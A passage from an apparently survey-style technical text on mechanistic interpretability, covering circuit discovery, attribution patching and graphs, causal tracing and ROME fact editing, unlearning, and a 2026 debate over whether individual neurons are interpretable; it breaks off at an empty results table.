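Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from corrupted prompts to define circuits for completing Python documentation. When tested with mean ablation instead, such circuits scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The sensitivity seems to grow with the number of edges ablated.

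### When circuits differ in edges but not in function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two kinds of test on a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On indirect object identification, keeping every outgoing edge gave the lower score, so neither test always gives the higher one. The extra edges evidently help with copying but reduce the logit difference on the other task.

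The circuits came from prompts with tokens of different frequencies, from rare to common, and they had different edges. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so different edges need not mean that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Edges found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others, and a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one range also gave different edges. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same procedure did find a difference in function.

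*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that different tasks in Gemma-3-12B share far more components than edges, so the tasks look alike when compared by components but partly separate when compared by edges. Since equivalent circuits can differ in their edges, low edge overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A more direct test is to run each task's circuit on the other task, where the formats allow it.

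### Approximate scores for edges

Patching 32,000 edges one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). If z_u is the output of component u on the original prompt, z_u′ its output on the other prompt and L the logit difference, the estimated effect of patching the edge from u to v is

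(z_u′ − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

Adding these scores over all receivers v gives the estimate for patching the whole of u. For head A in the linear example, the edge scores are −0.5 and +0.5, so the head's score is zero. Edge scores can therefore reveal a component that node scores miss. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains a common refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps where the model is nonlinear.

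Edges that score well individually may not form a faithful circuit together. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), researchers chose connected sets of edges by exact optimisation instead of greedily. The total scores rose significantly, but faithfulness did not rise to match. The researchers suspect that the edge scores are inaccurate, but interactions between edges would cause the same problem even with exact scores. The results in *Circuit Condensation* suggest such interactions. In indirect object circuits from models without that paper's special training, the median share of edges that mattered when cut alone was 0%.

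Selecting edges also takes a lot of memory, since their number grows with the square of the number of components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that selecting nodes instead takes 3 to 11 times less memory. This makes it possible to include single neurons, but the resulting circuit does not specify which connections between them matter.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

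Attribution graphs apply the same idea to dictionary latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they added error terms to correct the transcoder's output. They also froze all attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the layer normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt.

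With these frozen, every route between two latents that avoids other latents is linear. It runs through residual connections and through the matrices with which heads copy information between positions. If latent s has activation a_s, and w_{s→t} is the summed weight of all such routes to latent t, the edge between them is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The edges into t, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, add up exactly to the input that t receives before its threshold. But the graph does not explain why a head attended where it did. Take a head that gives weight α to "Mary", whose value adds 1 to the logit difference, and 1 − α to "John", whose value subtracts 1. Let an earlier signal s set the weight:

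α = 0.5 + 0.4s

output = α − (1 − α) = 0.8s

When s = 1, α is 0.9. A graph with frozen attention has an edge of +0.9 from "Mary" and an edge of −0.1 from "John". These sum to the correct output of 0.8, and s has no edge. But setting s to zero in the real model would reduce the output to zero.

The S-inhibition heads work much like s, since they change the name movers' queries. An attribution graph of indirect object identification could show the name's path from its position to the output but would leave out the step that selects it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect a similar gap in one of their own examples, in which a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, probably because it acts mainly on attention patterns.

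The graph also cannot show a latent affecting the output by changing the scale of the residual stream, so it misses the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation. The error terms have no incoming edges, so anything that passes through them cannot be traced back to the prompt. The reconstructed model matches the original exactly on the prompt, but it may respond differently to an intervention. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

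Frozen attention patterns remain common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction and notes that its direct effects are exact but exclude any influence on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly account for this influence by explaining attention patterns through interactions between latents and adding these to the graph. They can do this because a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each position. The number of pairs can be very large, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces it by training a model further until most attention links disappear. The resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution.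 But the extra training changes the weights, so the simpler graph describes the retrained model and may not describe the original.

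## Factual recall: where a fact is traced and where it can be edited

The experiments so far overwrite a model's activations during a single run. Researchers also use such experiments to decide where to change the weights permanently, assuming that a fact is best edited at the place that matters for recalling it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) overwrote activations and edited weights in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

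### Causal tracing

Their method for finding the site, causal tracing, is denoising with an unusual corrupted run. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they then restored the clean values at one site and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

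For 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and position recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, with the largest recovery at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

These figures come from sites of different widths. The 8.7 points come from restoring one vector in the residual stream, which already combines the outputs of many layers. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. The results therefore support a role for a band of MLP layers but provide little evidence about any one of them.

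A second experiment strengthens the case for MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a vector in the stream while holding that token's MLP layers at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The early vectors evidently help because later MLP layers process them. Freezing attention instead produced no such change.

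Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers detect the subject and write its properties into the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies these to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### The width of the window and the choice of corruption

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. Restoring a whole window produced a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten, which would not happen if the layers contributed independently.

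Part of the excess may come from measuring probabilities. Suppose two layers each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit, starting from a probability of 8.5%. Each alone raises the probability by 4.8 points, but together they raise it by 11.7. This can't be the whole explanation, because windows typically gave a peak at least 20% higher with other measures too. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window stops noisy information from passing through its layers, or that several layers together do something none can do alone.

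The kind of corruption mattered even more. Swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, almost eliminated the clear peak around layer 16. Across window sizes, corrupting the subject with noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping it did.

They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they found some evidence of this in indirect object identification. The name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. When noise corrupted the second mention of the subject, these heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered only about half of the logit difference, but it recovered the full difference when the corrupted prompt contained a different name instead of noise.

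Zhang and Nanda found that noise gave the less concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks, and they do not claim that it always exaggerates how localized an effect is. The two corruptions also test different things. Noise destroys even the information that the two subjects share, such as the fact that both are landmarks, while patching between similar prompts cannot trace this shared information. Much of the processing in the middle MLP layers may involve such properties.

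Even the importance of the subject's last token depends on the measure. The table gives the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at that token, divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens matter more than the last one.

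### Rank-one editing

To test whether the middle MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact in one of them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the down-projection W_out as a memory. Its keys are patterns of hidden activations and its values are the MLP outputs that W_out produces from them. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Find the key k by averaging the layer's hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 short random prefixes.
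2. Find an output t that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer writes it at that token. Gradient descent finds t, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the Space Needle in general.
3. Change W_out so that it turns k into t:

W_out′ = W_out + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (t − W_out k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C measures how hidden activations vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly t. For any other activation x, the edit adds (kᵀC⁻¹x)Λ to the output, and the choice of C keeps the coefficient kᵀC⁻¹x small on typical text. The edit is called "rank-one" because it only adds multiples of the single vector Λ.

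Meng and colleagues tested edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one on nearly all edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where tracing had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the facts are in those layers.

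### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

The match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers, then applied ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. The rewrite score measures success by the probability p of the new, false answer:

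rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

In most layers, the strength of a fact's tracing effect had almost no correlation with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). It should be positive if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Many facts also had their strongest tracing effect well outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

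Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit success one can predict from the choice of layer, and how much the tracing effect adds:

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| The same, scored on paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen a fact | ROME | 88.0% | 88.0% |
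| Force the right answer despite noise | fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The first row is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failed edits at the last layer. The paraphrase scores leave far more variation to predict, yet tracing adds only 2.4 points there.

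The other tasks test whether the mismatch arises because ROME inserts a new fact while tracing restores an old one. Even for erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter most, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods. The last task, which is the closest to tracing because it uses the same noisy input and target, gave the largest gain in rewrite score, 3.2 points. Restricting the main test to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers made no real difference.

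Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where the activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and that some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about middle layers, although the two groups disagree about how natural the idea is. Both cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT, but one group takes it as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, and the other as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

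### How an edit can succeed in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism. For a hidden activation x, a ROME edit adds (b·x)a to the MLP output, where a and b are fixed vectors. They compared it with an intervention on the activation itself:

x → x − (v·x)v

This resembles patching along a single direction, but v can have any length and no second prompt supplies a value. It changes the MLP output by −(v·x)W_out v. To imitate the edit, W_out v has to point along a, and v·x has to follow −b·x, up to a constant factor. The best v has the form

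v = αW_out⁺a + u

The first term is a pattern of hidden activations that W_out maps to a multiple of a, so it determines what the layer writes. The second term, u, lies in the kernel of W_out, so it adds nothing to the output and can be chosen to make v respond to the right subject. The spurious direction in MLP 8 of GPT-2 small has the same structure.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention was very similar to the ROME edit in its rewrite score, the direction it read from and its overall disturbance to the layer's output. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, which shows that this edit depends on differences between subjects that the original W_out discards. A different edit could still work without the kernel, because the test kept the rest of v at its fitted length.

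The three-unit network from earlier shows why a successful edit is then no evidence that the edited site stored the fact. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so h_1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the first weight from 0 to 4 is a rank-one edit, and it succeeds in changing the output at x = 1 from 1 to 5. In GPT-2 XL, an MLP layer's hidden activations likewise differ between subjects whether or not the layer supplies the fact, and an edited W_out can turn that difference into a new answer.

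This would explain why ROME works in so many layers. Causal tracing found the strongest MLP effect in layers 13 to 22, and most of layers 20 to 35 lie above that band. Makelov and colleagues don't consider it a fault if an edit uses a dormant route, because an edit is supposed to change the model. They think the mistake is to infer from the edit's success that the layer held the fact. They compared the two interventions only by rewrite score and size of the disturbance, so they leave open whether both have the same effect on related facts.

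### The dispute over single pairs of facts

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to search the hidden activations of one MLP layer at a time for directions that, when patched, would make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching the learned directions often changed the answer, but patching only their row-space parts mostly did not, and patching all of a layer's hidden activations had a negligible effect on the logit difference.

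Wu and colleagues object to training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts, because such a direction fits a trivial hypothesis, "return the other prompt's answer", which is true of any successful patch. The direction would probably fail on every other fact. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on held-out examples.

The critics are right that these directions explain nothing about how the model recalls facts, but Makelov and colleagues don't claim that they do. The objection does weaken the experiment as a warning about DAS, because with one training pair the search only has to find some difference between two activations, whereas the direction in MLP 8 had to work for new names and sentence templates. The experiment is mainly evidence against training on one pair.

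The result about ROME doesn't depend on this search, because Makelov and colleagues calculated v from the edit itself. ROME also fits each edit to a single fact, but an edit only has to change that fact.

### Later evidence on editing and unlearning

The strongest recent evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer comes from Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited facts at every layer of three models with a refined version of ROME, and found that one fixed layer usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On most datasets, its rewrite accuracy was above 0.95. The WikiBio dataset was the main exception, but even there the fixed layer did much better than causal tracing:

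| Model | Best layer for each fact | One fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The comparison somewhat favours the fixed layer because Datta and colleagues picked it by trying all layers on the same facts. However, layers they picked using other data also worked well on new facts. They then developed a way to find a good layer without trial edits, using gradients for both the old and new answers, and it outperformed causal tracing. Measurements inside the model can therefore help to choose a layer, at least when they take the intended change into account.

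The best evidence for localisation comes from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses path patching or simple classifiers to find where a model looks up a fact, then fine-tunes only there. Methods like this are hard to judge in ordinary models because nobody knows which weights hold a fact.

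Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all weights.

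Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but largely missed the weights that held them, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted the same attacks.

This shows that knowing the right weights would help, but not that causal tracing or any other current method can find them. Boglioni and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Lee and colleagues in which the success of unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had selected. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may also not be stored in a small, separate set of weights.

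That separation may matter as much as the location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and unlearning algorithms. With all three algorithms, removing the unwanted knowledge did less damage to the wanted knowledge in models that represented the two more separately. In *LACUNA*, the details to forget and the details to keep were in different weights by design, so part of the simple method's success may come from a separation that ordinary models lack.

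## Subject–verb agreement: neurons, layer outputs and dictionary latents compared

When *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several intervention sites on one task, single neurons from the hidden activations of MLP layers gave some of the smallest circuits. This suggests that hidden activations are not always a bad place to intervene, even though the spurious direction in MLP 8 of GPT-2 small and the direction that imitates a ROME edit both lie there. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu also co-wrote the 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues.

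The task is subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and should continue with a verb that matches the subject in number, even when another noun stands in between. Each prompt has a counterfactual partner in which the subject's number is different:

| Sentence type | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
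| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each sentence type, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

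### Building and scoring a circuit

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Arora and colleagues divided its activations into units in seven ways. Four used the model's own coordinates in the residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs and MLP hidden activations. The other three used the latents of public SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Each SAE has eight times as many latents as its activation has coordinates. The researchers counted a unit separately at each token position.

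For each division, they estimated how much every unit contributes to the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and kept the k units with the highest scores. They then set all the others to their average over the dataset and let the rest of the model compute as usual. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, m(∅) its value with every unit averaged, m(C) its value with only the circuit C left intact, and m(C̄) its value with only the circuit averaged. The two scores are

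faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because completeness is measured with the circuit removed. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5, and replacing every unit's activation with its average reduces it to 1. A circuit that gives 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model gives 1.4 without that circuit, the completeness is 0.1. Completeness helps detect redundancy, because if units outside the circuit could do the whole task, removing the circuit would hardly lower the logit difference.

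### One layer, two sets of coordinates

Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with comparable scores. The gap was about as large in Gemma-2-2B, and circuits in Gemma-2-9B also needed far fewer hidden activations than output coordinates.

This comparison is cleaner than most between sites because the only difference is how the researcher divides the site into parts. The down-projection is linear, so setting all hidden activations to their averages produces exactly the average MLP output. Both m(∅) and m(M) are therefore the same for the two sites, and overwriting either site as a whole would have the same effect.

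Earlier work had compared SAE latents with "neurons" that were actually coordinates of the MLP output. Each neuron writes to all of these coordinates. For example, a neuron with the output vector (1, −1, 1, 1) and an activation of 3 writes (3, −3, 3, 3). If a later layer reads along the same vector, each coordinate carries a quarter of the neuron's effect, so a circuit needs either the one neuron or all four coordinates to include the whole effect. In Llama, the output vector has 4,096 entries, and each coordinate also sums contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

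An SAE trained on the MLP output could learn a single latent for (1, −1, 1, 1), and its circuit would then look four times smaller than one made of output coordinates. But part of that reduction would come from undoing the down-projection's mixing, so comparisons of this kind overstated how much the learned dictionary added. Arora and colleagues note a similar gap in the work of Ameisen and colleagues, who compared their transcoder with neurons selected by activation size but did not run their own gradient-based tracing on neurons.

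To explain this, Arora and colleagues propose that hidden activations have a *privileged basis*, which means that the architecture treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions and so encourages features to line up with them. The nonlinearity does this because it acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on which axes it acts on. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

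Nothing comparable acts on single coordinates of the MLP output. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, provided that the matrices also absorb the weights of the normalisation layers. The architecture therefore does not favour features that line up with one coordinate of the stream.

Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the distribution of scores fits it. Hidden activations had more varied scores, with more outliers, than the other sites, so a few units could account for much of the total. Their scores were also spread more evenly across layers, while the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

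### Choosing the neurons with RelP

The first results came from integrated gradients, which refines attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several points between a unit's two activations. With ten points, the method needed ten backward passes, and the neuron circuits it found were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

The researchers then switched to *RelP*, which needs one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a version of the model whose nonlinear steps act as linear ones for the given prompt. It holds the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step fixed at their values on that prompt. This changes the gradients but not the model's outputs.

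MLP layers need one further correction. In Llama, each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number, both of which it computes from the residual stream:

a = g · σ(g) · u

Here σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 when g is strongly negative, which closes the gate. RelP freezes σ(g), which leaves the product of g and u. If σ(g) is 1, g is 2 and u is 3, then a is 6. Multiplying each of g and u by its gradient and adding the results gives 2·3 + 3·2 = 12, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient through such products, which keeps the total score the same from layer to layer.

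With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, so 200 is less than one in 2,000. RelP also improved circuits made of MLP output coordinates and those made of residual-stream coordinates. It slightly improved circuits made of SAE latents for MLP outputs, but not those made of SAE latents for the residual stream.

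Like attribution graphs, RelP freezes attention, so it can underrate a neuron that changes where later heads attend. But Arora and colleagues ran the final test on the original model with nothing frozen, so a poor ranking would have made the circuit look worse. The benefit of RelP seems to depend on the size of the units. On the *MIB* benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average score was the same as that of ordinary attribution patching.

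Hidden activations kept their advantage when the researchers scored units without the counterfactual prompts, and also when they then replaced the excluded units with zero instead of the average. In Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000 made little difference to the size of the circuits.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and selected edges between them, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. Scoring each edge by only the direct effect of one neuron on another worked better than including effects that passed through other neurons.

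Agreement may also be an easy task for a method that scores units one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked components almost identically on subject–verb agreement, but very differently on indirect object identification. On tasks where components interact strongly, the 200 neurons with the highest individual scores might make a much worse circuit.

### Why a neuron is a safer site than a learned direction

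Unlike Makelov and colleagues, Arora and colleagues didn't let an optimiser combine neurons into new directions. The algebra shows why this matters. Let w_i be the column of W_out that belongs to neuron i, and Δ_i the difference in its activation between two prompts. The layer's output then differs between the prompts by

W_out Δ = Δ_1 w_1 + Δ_2 w_2 + …

Patching neuron i changes the output by Δ_i w_i, which is one term of this sum. The neuron's variation determines the size of the change, and its output vector determines the direction. Patching a set of neurons changes the output by the sum of their terms. Mean ablation works the same way, but uses each neuron's average activation instead of its activation on the second prompt.

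Patching along a learned direction v instead changes the output by

(v·Δ) W_out v = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j Δ_i w_j

When i and j are equal, the neuron writes a scaled-down version of what it contributes in normal runs. In every other term, variation in one neuron moves the output along another neuron's vector. GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons produce about 9.4 million of these cross terms, and DAS adjusts v without any penalty for relying on them.

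In the three-unit network from earlier, one cross term explains the whole effect of the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Between the inputs 1 and 5, h_1 changes by 4 but has an output weight of 0, while h_2 stays constant but has an output weight of 2. The cross term is half the product of the change in h_1 and the output weight of h_2, which is ½ · 4 · 2 = 4.

Single-neuron results can still be misleading in other ways. Two neurons may write opposite vectors that cancel in normal runs, so patching only one has an effect that the layer as a whole never has. A circuit that keeps only the neurons that favour the right answer could also have a larger logit difference than the full model. But both effects come from what particular neurons write, and patching the neurons together would reveal the cancellation.

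One might expect neurons to lie mostly outside the kernel of W_out, since each of them writes something. In GPT-2 small, however, the opposite is true on average. Let P be the matrix that projects hidden activations onto the kernel, and e_i the axis of neuron i, a vector of length one. The squared length of the neuron's kernel part is

e_iᵀ P e_i = P_ii

which is the i-th entry on the diagonal of P. These entries add up to the trace of P, and the trace of a projection equals the number of dimensions it projects onto. W_out has full rank in GPT-2 small, so its kernel has exactly 2,304 dimensions:

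average of P_ii = 2,304 / 3,072 = 0.75

An average neuron therefore has 75% of its squared length in the kernel. In the three-unit network, the units have kernel shares of 1, 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2, the dimension of the kernel, as expected. For an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average is at least 71%.

The spurious direction in MLP 8, v_MLP, has a kernel part of length 0.65, which gives it a kernel share of roughly 42% of its squared length. This is well below the share for an average neuron in the same model. A rule that rejected directions with a large kernel share would discard most neurons and could still accept v_MLP. Wu and colleagues were right on this point, and their example shows the same reversal, with a kernel share of 80% for the faithful unit h_3 and 60% for the misleading direction.

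The kernel matters when the variation in a patch comes from the kernel but its effect comes from the row space. A neuron's axis also has a kernel part and a row-space part, but both change together whenever the neuron's activation changes, whether in a normal run or in a patch.

### What the selected neurons do

A small circuit is easier to study, but its size doesn't show what its neurons represent. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The neurons active at the subject and the next word were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether the noun was singular or plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons active at the last word were in very late layers and related to the number of the coming verb.

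These interpretations come from reading the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, and automatic descriptions of the same texts can miss the pattern in them. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest score at the subject. Arora and colleagues found that its negative activations occur on plural subjects in English, but the automatic description mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts".

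Interventions test such labels more directly. The researchers traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers 50 questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They found 257 high-scoring neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find similar groups in another model. Multiplying one group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

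This demonstration used one question and a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4 for each group, so some of the activations may never occur in normal runs. In a second experiment, on all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues multiplied a single "say a capital" neuron by factors from 0 to 2, and in most cases they could change the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence for that neuron's causal role, but not for the causal roles of the thousands of other neurons that have only descriptions.

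### The debate about neurons in late 2026

Most researchers had turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain another 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. The percentages do not measure the effect of an intervention.

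In a companion paper that followed on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A further, shared expert processes every token.

In their main causal experiment, an ablation, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts for each layer and token, and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This shows that the weak activations contribute little to prediction, even together. It doesn't show whether the remaining neurons are interpretable.

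Tigges and colleagues tested the interpretability of neurons using written descriptions that AI agents produced by experimenting on each one. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This tests prediction without changing the model, and it is lenient because random text seldom resembles the text on which a neuron fires. A harder test connected the description to the neuron's effect on the model. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

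In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons write. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream, even if it fires on many kinds of text. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, even though it makes the same contribution in both cases.

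They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret the output vectors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The lens averages the derivatives that link a layer to what comes later, using many token positions. Some positions add a lot of noise to this average. A newer version reduces the noise by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that give poor readings.

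In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though this figure depends on the lens and on what counts as unrelated. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The second test bears directly on their finding that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons even if each of them is easy to interpret.

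If neurons' output vectors have stable meanings, a researcher should be able to steer a model by adding them to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that these vectors steer about as well as vectors from trained methods. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron may therefore clearly affect the output without reliably indicating that a concept is present in the input.

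The first large replication of the sparsity result appeared on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token, counted over all layers. These are the results for the models without experts:

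| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
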